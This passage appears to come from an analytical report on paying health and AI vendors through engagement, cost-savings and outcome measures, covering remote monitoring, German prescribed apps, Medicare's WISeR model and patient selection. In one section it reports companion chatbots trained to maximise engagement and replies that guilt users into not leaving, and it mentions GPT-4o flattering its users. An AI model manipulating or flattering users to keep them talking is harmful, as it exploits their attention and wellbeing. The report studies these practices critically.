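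In 2022, 43% of monitored patients had no bill for at least one of the three components. This figure overstates the problem somewhat, because Medicare did not require practices to bill for all three, and a patient who had a device but never recorded 16 days of readings in a month would count as lacking one. It is more worrying that no provider billed any treatment management all year for 12% of patients, because Medicare may have paid for readings that nobody used.

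The 2025 analysis suggests that a small number of practices account for the worst of this. HHS OIG looked at 4,639 practices that billed routinely. At most of them, fewer than 1% of patients went without treatment management, but at 52 practices, more than 75% did. Another 45 had no earlier relationship with over 80% of the patients they billed for, and one practice had no earlier relationship with more than 30,000 of its patients. HHS OIG selected these practices because they were unusual. It did not review medical records, and it cautions that its measures do not establish fraud.

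Some of the abuse was a familiar kind of fraud. HHS OIG had already warned in 2023 about companies that cold-called people, signed them up and billed for monitoring that mostly never happened. But a practice that supplies a device, collects sixteen days of readings and never discusses them with the patient may not be breaking any rules. McDermott+'s *CMS proposes sweeping remote monitoring changes following OIG scrutiny* argues that many of the inspector general's concerns are inherent in the billing codes, because Medicare pays for the device and the treatment separately.

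Medicare also could not tell from the bills whether patients benefited. The claims did not show what kind of device a patient had, what it measured, or the readings. One provider billed for 23,569 hours of treatment management in 2022, although a year has only 8,760 hours. Staff can bill under a supervisor's number, so a dozen full-time nurses may have done the work, or it may not have been done at all. HHS OIG recommended that Medicare find a way to identify the data being monitored, and it still lists that recommendation as unimplemented.

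Remote monitoring seems to help some patients. In a 2023 study, Tang and colleagues compared Medicare patients with high blood pressure at practices that used a lot of monitoring with similar patients elsewhere. Fills of blood pressure prescriptions rose by about 3% relative to the comparison group. Emergency and hospital care for high blood pressure fell by about 9%, but chance could explain that difference. These modest gains come from what doctors did with the readings.

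In July 2026, CMS responded to the inspector general by proposing to pay for monitoring only when a practice's own employees do the clinical work. Practices could still buy a vendor's software. CMS also proposed requiring a face-to-face or video visit before monitoring starts and lowering the rates for several codes (Parikh, Simone and colleagues, 2026, *Medicare proposes significant changes to remote patient monitoring and remote therapeutic monitoring*). Virtual care companies protested against the employment rule, and CMS has postponed it from January 2027 to January 1, 2029 (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*). The rule may improve supervision, but it changes who collects the readings and leaves the payment measure as it was.

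CMS also asked for comments on replacing the 17 monitoring codes with four. A practice would get a single monthly payment only if the patient sent enough days of data and the staff spent at least 20 minutes on treatment, including a live conversation. This would end payment for a device alone. It would also make more money depend on each threshold, since a practice that stopped at 19 minutes would lose the device payment too.

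### Germany's prescribed apps

Germany bases the price of prescribed health apps partly on use and partly on other results. Since 2020, German doctors have been able to prescribe approved apps, known as DiGA, which the statutory health insurers pay for. The manufacturer has to show a benefit, usually in a randomized trial, either before the federal medicines and devices agency (BfArM) lists the app or during a provisional listing that normally lasts a year. The manufacturer sets its own price for the first year and then negotiates one with the insurers' national association. A prescription typically covers 90 days, and the insurer pays when the patient activates the app, so it pays as much for a patient who gives up after three days as for one who finishes the course.

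Insurers objected to paying for abandoned apps, and Germany's Digital Act of 2024 requires performance-based components to make up at least 20% of the price from January 1, 2026. The act also provides for continuously measuring how long and how often patients use each app, how satisfied they are, and how they rate their own health, and for publishing the results in BfArM's public directory. The 20% minimum applies to all the performance-based components together, and price negotiations determine the share that depends on use alone.

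For an app priced at €200, at least €40 would depend on performance. If use, satisfaction and self-reported health counted equally, about €13 of that would depend on use. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a payer who can measure only part of the job should use low-powered incentives like this one. A manufacturer would still find it worthwhile to send a few reminders for €13, but it would have much less reason to redesign its product around log-ins than if its whole fee depended on them.

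German insurers also have better evidence of benefit than Medicare had for remote monitoring, because a trial has usually shown that patients offered the app do better than patients who are not. But the trial tested a particular version. If the manufacturer then tunes the app to increase use, the newer version may keep patients using it longer without helping them more. The other two components, patient satisfaction and self-rated health, would not reliably reveal this. Patients can be satisfied with an app that flatters them, as users of GPT-4o were, and their ratings of their own health can improve through natural recovery and regression to the mean.

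### Does more use mean more benefit?

People who use digital mental health programmes more tend to improve more. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Gan and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 between engagement and improvement. Even if that relationship were entirely causal, differences in use would account for roughly 6% of the variation in how much people improve, and much of the relationship may not be causal.

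Suppose an app has no effect, and half of its 100 patients are getting better for other reasons. Those who are improving have more energy and hope, so 60% of them are still using the app after two months, compared with 30% of the rest. Of the 45 remaining users, 30 (67%) are improving, as are 20 (36%) of the 55 who left. The vendor could truthfully report that active users are almost twice as likely to improve as those who left.

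Patients may also stop using the app because they have recovered. In that case, perhaps only 40% of the improving patients stay, because the others no longer need the app, while 60% of the rest stay in the hope that it will eventually work. The same calculation then gives 40% improving among users and 60% among those who left, which makes the useless app look harmful. An effective app could look useless for the same reason, and a payer that rewarded continued use would pay the vendor less if its app cured people quickly.

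There is some evidence of this second pattern in traditional therapy. Barkham and colleagues (2006) studied British primary care patients who ended therapy by agreement after 1 to 12 sessions. Among those who started above the clinical cut-off, 88% of patients with one session had improved reliably and ended below the cut-off, compared with 62% of those with twelve. Patients and therapists tend to stop when the patient is well enough, so slower cases accumulate more sessions, and the difference doesn't show that sessions make people worse. The study left out patients who dropped out, many of whom were probably doing badly.

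Randomized trials avoid both problems by assigning the amount of treatment. Bruijniks and colleagues (2020) offered 200 adults with depression either one or two therapy sessions a week, with the same maximum number of sessions. The twice-weekly group had clearly lower depression scores after six months. So the intensity of treatment can matter a good deal, at least when a human therapist provides it. This is a reason to pay for a schedule that a trial has tested, but only a weak reason to pay for minutes in an app, which might be spent on therapy exercises or idle chat.

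Heavier use of general chatbots can accompany worse outcomes. Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks, but participants chose how long to spend on it. Those who spent more time each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on the chatbot. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so this correlation is no better evidence of causation than the correlations between heavier use and better outcomes.

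### AI tuned to keep its users

It is much easier to train an AI system to increase use than to lower PHQ-9 scores, because every message shows whether the user kept talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes how Chai, a companion app, trained a reward model on its users' behaviour, such as whether a conversation continued. The app then generated several replies to each message and sent the one with the highest predicted score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, average conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%.

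A service can also retain users by making it awkward to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 farewells across six popular companion apps. They counted replies that tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or ignoring the goodbye. The first version of the paper found such tactics in 43% of farewells, and a later version reported 37%.

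They then ran experiments with 3,300 American adults, who chatted with a companion and received either an ordinary goodbye or one of these replies. The manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, partly because people who get an ordinary goodbye have little reason to write again. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Some wrote back only to object, and a payer that counted messages would record their objections as engagement. The tactics also made people more inclined to give up the app, so they might lower engagement measured over several months even while raising it on a daily measure.

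None of this shows that clinical products behave the same way. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions and advertising, and no health plan was paying for these conversations. A clinical vendor also has a medical director and a licence it could lose. De Freitas and colleagues did not establish whether the replies came from deliberate design, training on engagement, or imitation of clingy people in the training data. One of the six apps, the wellness app Flourish, produced no manipulative farewells, so a company can evidently avoid them.

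These studies support a narrower conclusion about clinical products. The Chai tests show that ordinary methods can increase use substantially, and the farewell experiments show that some of the extra use can be unwelcome. A therapy app paid per active day would earn more from extra use whether or not patients welcomed it. If a patient says goodnight to a therapy chatbot at eleven but is still typing at one, the extra two hours count as engagement even though the patient has lost that much sleep, which matters in depression.

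### Use as a minimum

The best argument for measuring use is that an app cannot treat a patient who never opens it. Under ACCESS, a vendor that helps nobody can still collect half its fee, which shows why a payer might want to require a minimum level of use. A rule that the vendor earns nothing for a patient until that patient completes a few treatment sessions would stop payment for people who enrol but never use the service. It would also reveal failures within weeks, long before outcome data could.

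Vendors paid for a minimum level of use will still chase patients who are just short of it. A low minimum reduces the damage, because most patients who are receiving real treatment will reach it without special effort. The damage is smaller still if the payer counts only activities that are part of the treatment, such as completing a planned exercise or having a clinician review a week of blood pressure readings, because these take more than a tap on a notification. Use above the minimum should earn the vendor nothing, so that it has no reason to prolong treatment. A patient who recovers in the sixth week and deletes the app should count as having completed the course.

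A payer can also collect data on use without basing payment on it, to check the results a vendor claims. Suppose a vendor reports that depression scores fell by 6 points among patients who completed the programme, and the payer finds that they also fell by 6 points among patients who enrolled and answered the questionnaires but never opened a session. This would give the payer good reason to ask for a randomized comparison before renewing the contract, though it would not prove that the programme is useless, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

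## Cost savings: paying for spending that did not happen

A payer that doesn't trust symptom scores or log-ins can look at its own bills. If a service keeps people healthier, some of them should need fewer hospital stays, and the payer should spend less. Some contracts therefore give the vendor a share of the savings.

The contract calculates the savings by subtraction:

savings = benchmark − actual spending.

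The benchmark is the estimated cost without the service, and it usually comes from a formula. Anyone who can influence that formula or the choice of people it covers can change the payment without changing anyone's care.

### How the benchmark determines the payment

Suppose the members of a health plan cost $6,000 a year on average, and a vendor enrols those who were most expensive this year, at an average of $30,000. The correlation between a member's spending in one year and the next is 0.4. If nobody does anything, these members can expect to cost

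6,000 + 0.4 × (30,000 − 6,000) = $15,600

next year. That is a fall of 48% with no programme at all. Many of them were expensive because of something that happened once, such as a hip replacement or a car accident. This is the same regression to the mean that lowers depression scores, but it is much stronger here because spending varies far more from year to year than PHQ-9 scores do between two readings. The formula assumes that average spending and its spread stay constant, so rising medical prices would make the fall somewhat smaller.

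Now suppose the vendor's service really saves $600 per member, reducing the cost of each member's care from $15,600 to $15,000. The contract pays the vendor 30% of the savings.

| Benchmark | Amount | Measured savings | Vendor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' own spending last year, plus 6% for rising prices | $31,800 | $16,800 | $5,040 |
| Members' own spending last year | $30,000 | $15,000 | $4,500 |
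| Spending in a randomized comparison group | $15,600 | $600 | $180 |
| Average spending of the whole plan | $6,000 | −$9,000 | $0 |

The vendor does the same work in every row. Under the first benchmark, the payer spends $5,040 per member on a service that saved it $600. Under the last, the vendor earns nothing for a useful service.

Even with a fair benchmark, measured savings depend partly on luck. Suppose the vendor has 1,000 members, the payer compares them with 1,000 similar people, and individual spending has a standard deviation of $40,000, which is plausible for people this ill. The difference between the two averages will have a standard deviation of about $1,800, three times the real saving in the example. If the service has no effect, the vendor will still appear to save money in about half of all years. A vendor that takes 30% of any savings but owes nothing for losses would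 earn about $214,000 a year on average from chance alone. Making the vendor repay its share of losses would remove that average gain, but a small company might not survive a bad year.

Employers often buy several services at once, so more than one vendor can claim the same savings. If a diabetes app, a blood pressure programme and a health coach all enrol the member who used to cost $30,000, each vendor can report the full $14,400 fall as its own saving.

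### What randomized trials found

Camden, New Jersey, had a nationally known programme for people who were often in hospital. Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited them at home after discharge, went with them to medical appointments and helped them apply for benefits. Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 patients to this programme or to usual care. Patients in the programme received an average of 7.6 home visits, so the staff clearly delivered the care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme's patients were back in hospital, compared with 61.7% of the control group.

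A before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look very successful. The share of its patients with a hospital admission fell from 100% in the six months before enrolment to 62% in the six months after. The entry rule accounts for nearly all of this 38-percentage-point drop, because patients could join only if they had already had another admission in the previous six months, which guaranteed a starting rate of 100%.

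A different baseline reverses the result. The same patients' chance of an admission rose by 29 points when compared with the period from 12 to 18 months before enrolment. A vendor could collect a large payment or owe one, depending on which six months the contract used as the baseline.

The trial could not rule out a reduction of up to 6 percentage points, which might be worthwhile. Finkelstein and colleagues also note that some programmes for patients leaving hospital have reduced readmissions in randomized trials, mostly among people with less complicated lives than Camden's patients.

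The Illinois Workplace Wellness Study found a different error, caused by who chooses to take part. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (2019), Jones, Molitor and Reif recruited 4,834 University of Illinois employees and randomly offered 3,300 of them a two-year programme that included health screening, a health-risk questionnaire, classes, paid time off to attend, and rewards of up to $650. About 56% of those offered the programme completed the screening and questionnaire in the first year.

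They then estimated the effect on medical spending in two ways. When they compared participants with employees who had been offered the programme but had not joined, as a typical evaluation would, it seemed to save about $104 per participant per month, even after adjusting for many differences between the groups. When they used the random assignment, spending seemed to rise by $52 a month, which chance could easily explain. Participants' medical spending had already been $115 a month lower than the others' before the programme began.

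An employer that had promised a vendor 30% of the apparent savings would have owed roughly $690,000 for the first year. After 30 months, the researchers still found no significant effect on spending. The trial's 95% confidence intervals excluded 84% of the estimates for medical spending and absence from work in earlier studies. A second large randomized trial of a wellness programme, by Song and Baicker (2019), also found no effect on spending.

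In Illinois, a before-and-after comparison would have made the opposite error and shown the programme as harmful. Average spending was $479 a month in the group offered the programme before it began, and $576 a month in the study during the first year, though the two figures cover somewhat different sets of employees. The programme had not selected people for high spending, so there was no unusually high starting level to fall from, and ordinary growth in costs would have been mistaken for an effect of the programme.

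Neither programme used AI, and a poor result for home visits or wellness classes is weak evidence about whether software can save money. But the errors come from the comparisons, so they would affect an AI vendor's figures in the same way.

PHTI has assessed products that are closer to care-delivering AI. In March 2024, it reviewed digital tools for managing type 2 diabetes, most of which combine a connected glucose meter with coaching. It concluded that the tools typically lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, by only about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points more than usual care did. It also concluded that they raised total spending because they cost more than the care they avoided. Some of the companies disputed this, arguing that PHTI had left out newer evidence.

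Whaley and colleagues (2019), several of whom worked for the diabetes company Livongo, had reached a very different figure, estimating savings of $88 per member per month. They compared changes in spending among members with changes among similar people who had not joined. That is better than a simple before-and-after comparison because it removes lasting differences between the groups. But people who sign up for a diabetes programme may have just resolved to look after themselves, which insurance records don't show.

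PHTI's other assessments were more favourable. PHTI found that remote programmes led by physical therapists for muscle and joint pain worked about as well as clinic visits and cost less. For blood pressure, it supported products that actively manage medication, even though it expected them to increase spending at first. The savings come years later, when some patients avoid a stroke. These products would fail under a contract that counts one year's savings, and a vendor paid under it would have no reason to build them.

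### Spending less by providing less care

Spending also falls when patients go without care they need. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which began in 1974, randomly assigned families to insurance plans with different charges for care. People who had to pay more used less care, and they cut back on effective care about as much as on care of little value. AI might distinguish between the two kinds of care better than families did, but paying a share of savings rewards both kinds of cut equally.

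A health plan might use a chatbot to advise members with chest pain on whether to go to an emergency department, where a visit costs the plan $2,000. If a new version persuades 100 more people to stay at home, the plan saves $200,000. If two of them were having heart attacks, and the delay adds $50,000 to the cost of treating each one, the measured savings are still $100,000. If one of the two dies at home, the savings are larger because the plan does not pay to treat that person. The ACCESS penalty for substitute care also gives vendors an incentive to discourage care, though a weaker one.

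Cost can also be a poor basis for deciding who gets extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes with additional nursing and appointments. It predicted each patient's future medical costs accurately for both Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. At the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of automatic referrals from 18% to 47%.

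The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it reduced the bias by 84% by having the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost. New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, and demanded an investigation. In 2024, the federal government issued a civil rights rule requiring health care organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from such tools. The algorithm was not tied to a savings contract, and its designers presumably chose to predict cost because it was easy to measure.

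A payment based on savings would give a vendor a reason to keep the biased version. A woman with untreated diabetes who rarely sees a doctor might cost her plan $800 a year. If the vendor finds her and gets her proper treatment, her costs might rise to $3,000, which would count as a $2,200 loss under the contract. The vendor could save more on patients who already use a lot of care.

Medicare Advantage plans have a broader version of this incentive. Medicare pays these private insurers a fixed amount per member, adjusted for illness, and they keep much of what they don't spend. One large expense is care in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. naviHealth, another UnitedHealth subsidiary, used nH Predict to compare each patient with past cases and estimate how long the patient would need this care. In 2023, the news site STAT reported that managers had told employees to keep patients'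 stays within 1% of the predicted length.

Families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota that November. They alleged that the company had used the tool to override doctors and cut off care, knowing that it was usually wrong. UnitedHealth denies this and says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions but helps staff and families plan for the care a patient may need. It says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed to the exchange of evidence, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

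The complaint's best-known claim is that the tool had an error rate above 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower. But according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of members appeal, so nearly all denials stood whether or not they were right. The office of Rep. DelBene (2026) cites a federal inspector general's finding that Medicare Advantage plans lost 95% of appeals over denied care after a hospital stay. That figure also covers only appealed denials, but it is hard to reconcile with careful first decisions.

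### A share of averted spending: the WISeR model

Medicare now pays AI vendors directly for spending that doesn't happen. Its WISeR model (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in six states on January 1, 2026 and runs through 2031. Vendors use AI to review doctors' requests for certain services before Medicare pays for them. The software does not deliver care, but WISeR is the clearest current example of a savings payment applied to an AI system.

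Medicare has reason to want such reviews. The services reviewed include knee arthroscopy for arthritis, which did no better than sham surgery in randomized trials, and skin substitutes for wounds, on which Medicare's spending had risen sharply. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, Medicare pays its existing contractors for reviews based on what the reviews cost. Those contractors therefore earn no more by refusing a request than by approving it.

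WISeR vendors get a percentage of the savings. Under the original formula, quoted in PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?*, Medicare calculates those savings by counting the requests that the vendor refused and that never led to a paid claim, then multiplying by the average payment for that service in the region over the previous 12 months. CCAGW (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the model, puts the vendor's share at 10% to 20%. CMS revised the payment method in December 2025, according to the version history in its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), so some details may have changed. Vendors still receive a share of averted spending.

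The formula counts the full price of a refused service as savings. If a patient is refused a nerve stimulator and spends the next year taking painkillers and making emergency visits, the formula as quoted does not subtract the cost of that care.

CMS disputes the charge that this rewards denials. The agency believes that vendors have an incentive to get each decision right the first time, according to DLA Piper's summary (2026). The safeguards partly support that argument. A human clinician must review every denial, according to a question-and-answer sheet published by Warren County, New Jersey. The National Law Review reports that doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, at the vendor's expense, and that vendors with many inaccurate decisions can lose money or their place in the model. Medicare can also withhold the vendor's payment for up to a year when a doctor resubmits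 a request, and it takes the payment back if the doctor provides the service anyway and wins an appeal.

Most of these safeguards depend on someone contesting the decision. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a service costs $4,000 and the vendor's share is 15%, so each lasting denial earns it $600. The vendor wrongly denies a request that meets Medicare's criteria, which creates $40 of extra work for its clinicians and software. If 90% of doctors resubmit and win, and the other 10% give up, the vendor earns an average of $60 per wrongful denial, or $20 after the extra work. Wrongful denials are profitable whenever more than about 7% of doctors or patients give up. To remove the profit at a 10% rate, audits would have to cost the vendor an average of more than $20 per wrongful denial, including those the auditors never see. Cheaper review would make the problem worse, because the cost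 of handling resubmissions helps deter wrongful denials.

Early evidence on WISeR comes mainly from its critics. EFF, a digital rights group, obtained CMS records from the first few months and found that vendors had missed the 72-hour target for many requests. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Sen. Cantwell's office published a survey in which Washington State hospitals complained of denials that did not match clinical criteria and of more time spent on appeals. Hospitals are not neutral, since they lose income when Medicare refuses a service, but CMS's own records show the missed deadlines. The delays may be start-up problems rather than an effect of the payment rule, since under the quoted formula a vendor earns nothing from a request it has not decided.

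By June 2026, CMS had not published comprehensive data on the model, according to DelBene's office. Without denial rates and audit results, nobody outside the agency can tell how many refusals were correct. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, KFF expected a modest effect in the first year because few patients use the affected services. A Senate motion to advance a repeal failed 46 to 50 on July 16, according to Becker's *Senate Republicans block effort to repeal Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*.

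### The case for cost measures

Insurance claims are much harder for a vendor to alter than a questionnaire it administers itself. Hospitals, pharmacies and laboratories submit the claims to get paid for their own work, and the payer already holds them. Claims also cover events that a narrower measure misses. If a blood pressure app overmedicates a patient who then faints and breaks a hip, the patient counts as a success under the blood pressure target, but the hip operation appears in the claims.

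Lower spending is also a benefit. Patients and taxpayers pay for unnecessary scans and avoidable hospital stays, so a programme that prevents them helps even if nobody's symptoms improve.

The largest American test of payment for savings involves accountable care organizations (ACOs), groups of doctors and hospitals that take responsibility for the cost and quality of their patients' care. In Medicare's Shared Savings Program, an ACO that spends less than its benchmark keeps part of the difference. Gross savings for 2025 were $7.4 billion, as LaPointe (2026) reports in *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth*. The ACOs received $4.9 billion of that, leaving Medicare a net saving of $2.5 billion. The Priority Review's *Medicare Shared Savings Program saved more than $2.5 billion in 2025* (2026), a summary of the Medicare agency's announcement, adds that 80% of ACOs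 earned a payment.

The $2.5 billion is a saving relative to benchmarks. To set each one, Medicare starts with what an ACO's patients cost in the three years before its current agreement, then adjusts for national and regional spending growth, how the ACO's costs compare with its neighbours', and how ill the patients are. This benchmark is far better than last year's spending alone, because three years of data smooth out some one-off events and the ACO does not pick patients for a single expensive year. But it isn't a randomized comparison, and ACOs can affect it, for example when doctors with expensive patients leave.

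Small errors in the benchmark matter because the savings are small relative to total spending. For 2024, CMS's *Medicare Shared Savings Program Accountable Care Organizations* (2025) reports net savings of $245 per patient and gross savings of $651. If these patients cost Medicare roughly $13,000 a year each, benchmarks 2% too high would add $260 per patient in savings that never happened, more than the reported net savings. An error of the same size could also hide $260 per patient in real savings if the benchmarks were too low.

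Independent studies suggest that part of the saving is real. McWilliams and colleagues (2018) ignored the official benchmarks and compared changes in spending among ACO patients with changes among other Medicare patients in the same areas. They found that ACOs run by physician groups saved Medicare $256 million in 2015 after subtracting bonuses. ACOs that included hospitals produced no net savings, perhaps because a hospital loses income when it prevents an admission. In the official results for 2024, net savings were also higher at mostly physician-led ACOs ($319 per patient) than at mostly hospital-led ones ($180).

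The payer also has to consider how much of the saving it pays out. Gross savings grew by roughly $0.8 billion between 2024 and 2025, but payments to ACOs grew by about the same amount, from $4.1 billion to $4.9 billion, so Medicare's net saving stayed at about $2.5 billion. In a separate Medicare programme for kidney disease, the payments exceeded the savings. *Nephrologists Weigh Wins, Losses From 5 Years of Value-Based Kidney Care* (McNulty, 2026) reports that in 2023 the programme increased well-planned starts to dialysis by 31% and dialysis at home by 10%. Medicare's net spending still rose by $304.8 million, mainly because of the incentive payments.

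Speakers at the conference that McNulty covered said kidney practices were leaving partly because Medicare had reset benchmarks at the end of the year. A payer can be tempted to lower the benchmark once a vendor succeeds. If each year's benchmark is the previous year's spending, a vendor that permanently cuts a patient's annual costs from $15,600 to $15,000 earns its share of the $600 only once, although the payer keeps saving $600 every year.

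## Choosing, keeping and dropping patients

Success rates, engagement figures and savings all depend on which patients a vendor has. Patient selection means enrolling, keeping or dropping people according to how they will affect the payment measure. A vendor can select patients during recruitment and treatment, and the payment rules may let it exclude some of them from the calculation afterwards. Selection can improve a vendor's results without improving anyone's care, even if every score and insurance claim is accurate.

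### What leaving people out is worth

Suppose 1,000 people with depression want to join a vendor's ACCESS programme. Half have a 60% chance of meeting their targets. The other half, perhaps because they have been depressed for years, have a 30% chance. If everyone joins, 45% succeed, and the vendor earns 90% of the full payment because Medicare pays in full only if at least 50% succeed. If the vendor leaves out half of the second group, 50% of the remaining patients succeed and Medicare pays the full amount per patient.

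| Patients enrolled | Successes | Success rate | Share of full payment | Medicare pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easier, 500 harder | 450 | 45% | 90% | $129,600 |
| 500 easier, 250 harder | 375 | 50% | 100% | $108,000 |
| 750 easier, 250 harder | 525 | 52.5% | 100% | $144,000 |

In the second row, the vendor earns more per patient but $21,600 less in total because it has fewer patients. Each of the 250 people it left out would have brought in $86.40, so leaving them out is profitable only if finding and treating each one costs more than that. If the cost is $100 a patient, the vendor gains $3,400 by leaving them out, and if it is $20, the vendor loses $16,600. Cheap software therefore weakens the incentive to turn people away, as long as the vendor has room for everyone.

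The incentive returns if the vendor can fill the empty places with easier patients, as in the last row. It then earns $14,400 more than with the original group, so the swap is worthwhile if finding each replacement costs less than about $58 extra.

Under ACCESS, a vendor has to choose early which patients to keep, because dropouts count as failures. It has 60 days after a patient joins to submit the first scores, and if it misses the deadline, CMS removes the patient from its list. In principle, a vendor could watch how new patients use the app for a few weeks and let the deadline pass for the unpromising ones. But CMS would have a record of the lapsed enrolments, and a vendor with many of them would stand out.

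### Maine's contracts for addiction treatment

Maine tried something similar with human clinicians. In mid-1992, the state's Office of Substance Abuse began to consider the results of the nonprofit addiction programmes it funded when it set their budgets. The results included whether clients had stopped or reduced their drug use. Clinicians reported them to the state at admission and discharge, so the programmes supplied the data that affected their own funding. The contracts also set goals for serving groups such as homeless people, which suggests that the state expected some programmes to avoid difficult clients.

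Shen (2003) tested whether they did. She used the state's records for fiscal years 1991 to 1995 and classified each outpatient client as "most severe" or not. She compared clients whose treatment the Office funded with clients at the same programmes whose treatment was paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The new contracts did not cover the Medicaid clients. After the contracts began, the share of most severe clients fell by 7 percent in the Office-funded group and rose by 2 percent in the Medicaid group. The result held after Shen adjusted for other differences between clients.

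Her measure of severity came from the programmes' own admission records, which is a weakness. But clinicians who wanted to show improvement had a reason to exaggerate how ill clients were at the start, so false reports would more likely have hidden the selection than created it.

The reported results may also have been better than the true ones. Lu (1999), in *Separating the True Effect from Gaming in Incentive‐Based Contracts in Health Care*, developed a way to estimate how much of a reported gain is real. The method treats the true outcome as unobserved and requires several imperfect measures of it, including at least one that clinicians cannot affect through their reports.

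Suppose that before the contracts, a 10-point rise in reported abstinence usually went with a 4-point fall in drunk-driving arrests, which the police record. After the contracts begin, reported abstinence rises by 10 points but arrests fall by only 2. About half of the reported gain is probably a change in reporting. Lu applied a more elaborate version of this comparison to Maine and found evidence of gaming, which held up in most of her checks. Lu and Ma (2006), in *Financial Incentives and Gaming in Alcohol Treatment*, later looked for false reports more directly by building indicators of misreporting from two data sets on about 700 episodes of alcohol treatment.

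Maine's outpatient programmes did treat fewer of the most severe users, as Shen found, but at least part of this change may have been good for those people, because some may have needed more intensive treatment. Lu, Ma and Yuan (2003), in *Risk selection and matching in performance-based contracting*, found that the contracts led to more referrals and a better match between how ill clients were and how intensively programmes treated them. They also estimated an increase in dumping, meaning that programmes got rid of clients they did not want, but it was small enough to be chance.

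Other addiction contracts have not had this effect. *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health*, a systematic review, describes a Delaware scheme that, from 2002, rewarded programmes for filling their places and keeping patients active in treatment. Participation improved, and the programmes' patients seemed, if anything, more severely ill than before. A programme that earns money by filling its places has little reason to turn people away. *Drug treatment service procurement*, another review, also concluded that financial incentives had not led programmes to select people they were not meant to serve.

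Stronger incentives may matter more. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied Dutch contracts with private companies that helped unemployed and disabled people find work. Over several years, the contracts moved from paying partly for results to paying only for them. The companies selected easier clients, but this had little effect on the programme's outcomes.

### Report cards for heart surgery

The best evidence that selection can hurt patients comes from public rankings. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. Payment did not depend directly on the rates, but a surgeon with a bad ranking could lose patients and reputation.

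Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared Medicare patients in these two states with patients elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. A surgeon can usually decline to perform a bypass, but a hospital has to take almost anyone who arrives with a heart attack. So if bypass patients as a group became healthier and heart attack patients did not, surgeons were probably choosing healthier patients.

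The researchers measured illness by what Medicare had spent on each patient's hospital care in the previous year. Between 1990 and 1994, average prior spending for bypass patients fell by 7% in New York and Pennsylvania, from $4,850 to $4,511, and hardly changed in the other states. For heart attack patients, the average rose by 8% to 9% in both groups of states. After further adjustments, the researchers estimated that report cards had lowered average prior spending among bypass patients by 4% to 5%.

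The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, but all of the extra operations went to healthier patients, who gained no measurable benefit. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open a blocked artery, and waited longer for treatment. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 points, from 9.4%, and their rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points. One version of the analysis also found more deaths among them, but another did not.

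Among patients who had a bypass, deaths within a year fell by about 1 percentage point. Earlier studies had looked only at these patients and concluded that report cards improved care. Dranove and colleagues got the same result with the same method, but the opposite result when they included everyone who might have needed an operation. Medicare's planned directory of ACCESS vendors will also cover only people who enrolled.

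Better matching could again explain the change in who had surgery. If the sickest patients benefit most from the best hospitals, a ranking might help them reach those hospitals. Dranove and colleagues found signs of this, since teaching hospitals in the two states received sicker heart attack patients than before. But the sicker patients still did worse overall. The study covers only the first few years, so it would have missed any benefits from hospitals that improved slowly. The changes in treatment disappear when the analysis allows for separate long-term trends in New York and Pennsylvania, but the worse outcomes remain.

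In a 1996 survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons admitted that report cards had led them to accept healthier candidates for surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

### Patients whom English doctors left out of the count

Britain's Quality and Outcomes Framework lets family doctors exclude a patient from a target while still treating them, a practice called exception reporting. Doctors can use it when a patient ignores three invitations to a check-up, refuses a treatment or cannot tolerate a drug.

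There are good reasons for a rule that excludes some patients from a payment measure. A doctor who loses money whenever a patient's blood pressure stays high has a reason to prescribe another drug to a frail woman who keeps falling, and excluding her removes that reason. Exclusion also protects practices whose patients refuse treatment more often than most.

But exclusions also make targets easier to reach. Suppose a practice earns full payment when 70% of its patients with high blood pressure have it under control, and 65 of its 100 such patients do. If it excludes eight of the other 35, its rate rises to 65 out of 92, or about 71%. *Mind the gap* (2008) points out that targets were already below 100% before exclusions, so a practice can earn the maximum while many eligible patients go untreated. It accepts the clinical case for exclusions but argues that, once doctors have removed unsuitable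 patients, full payment should require treating everyone who remains.

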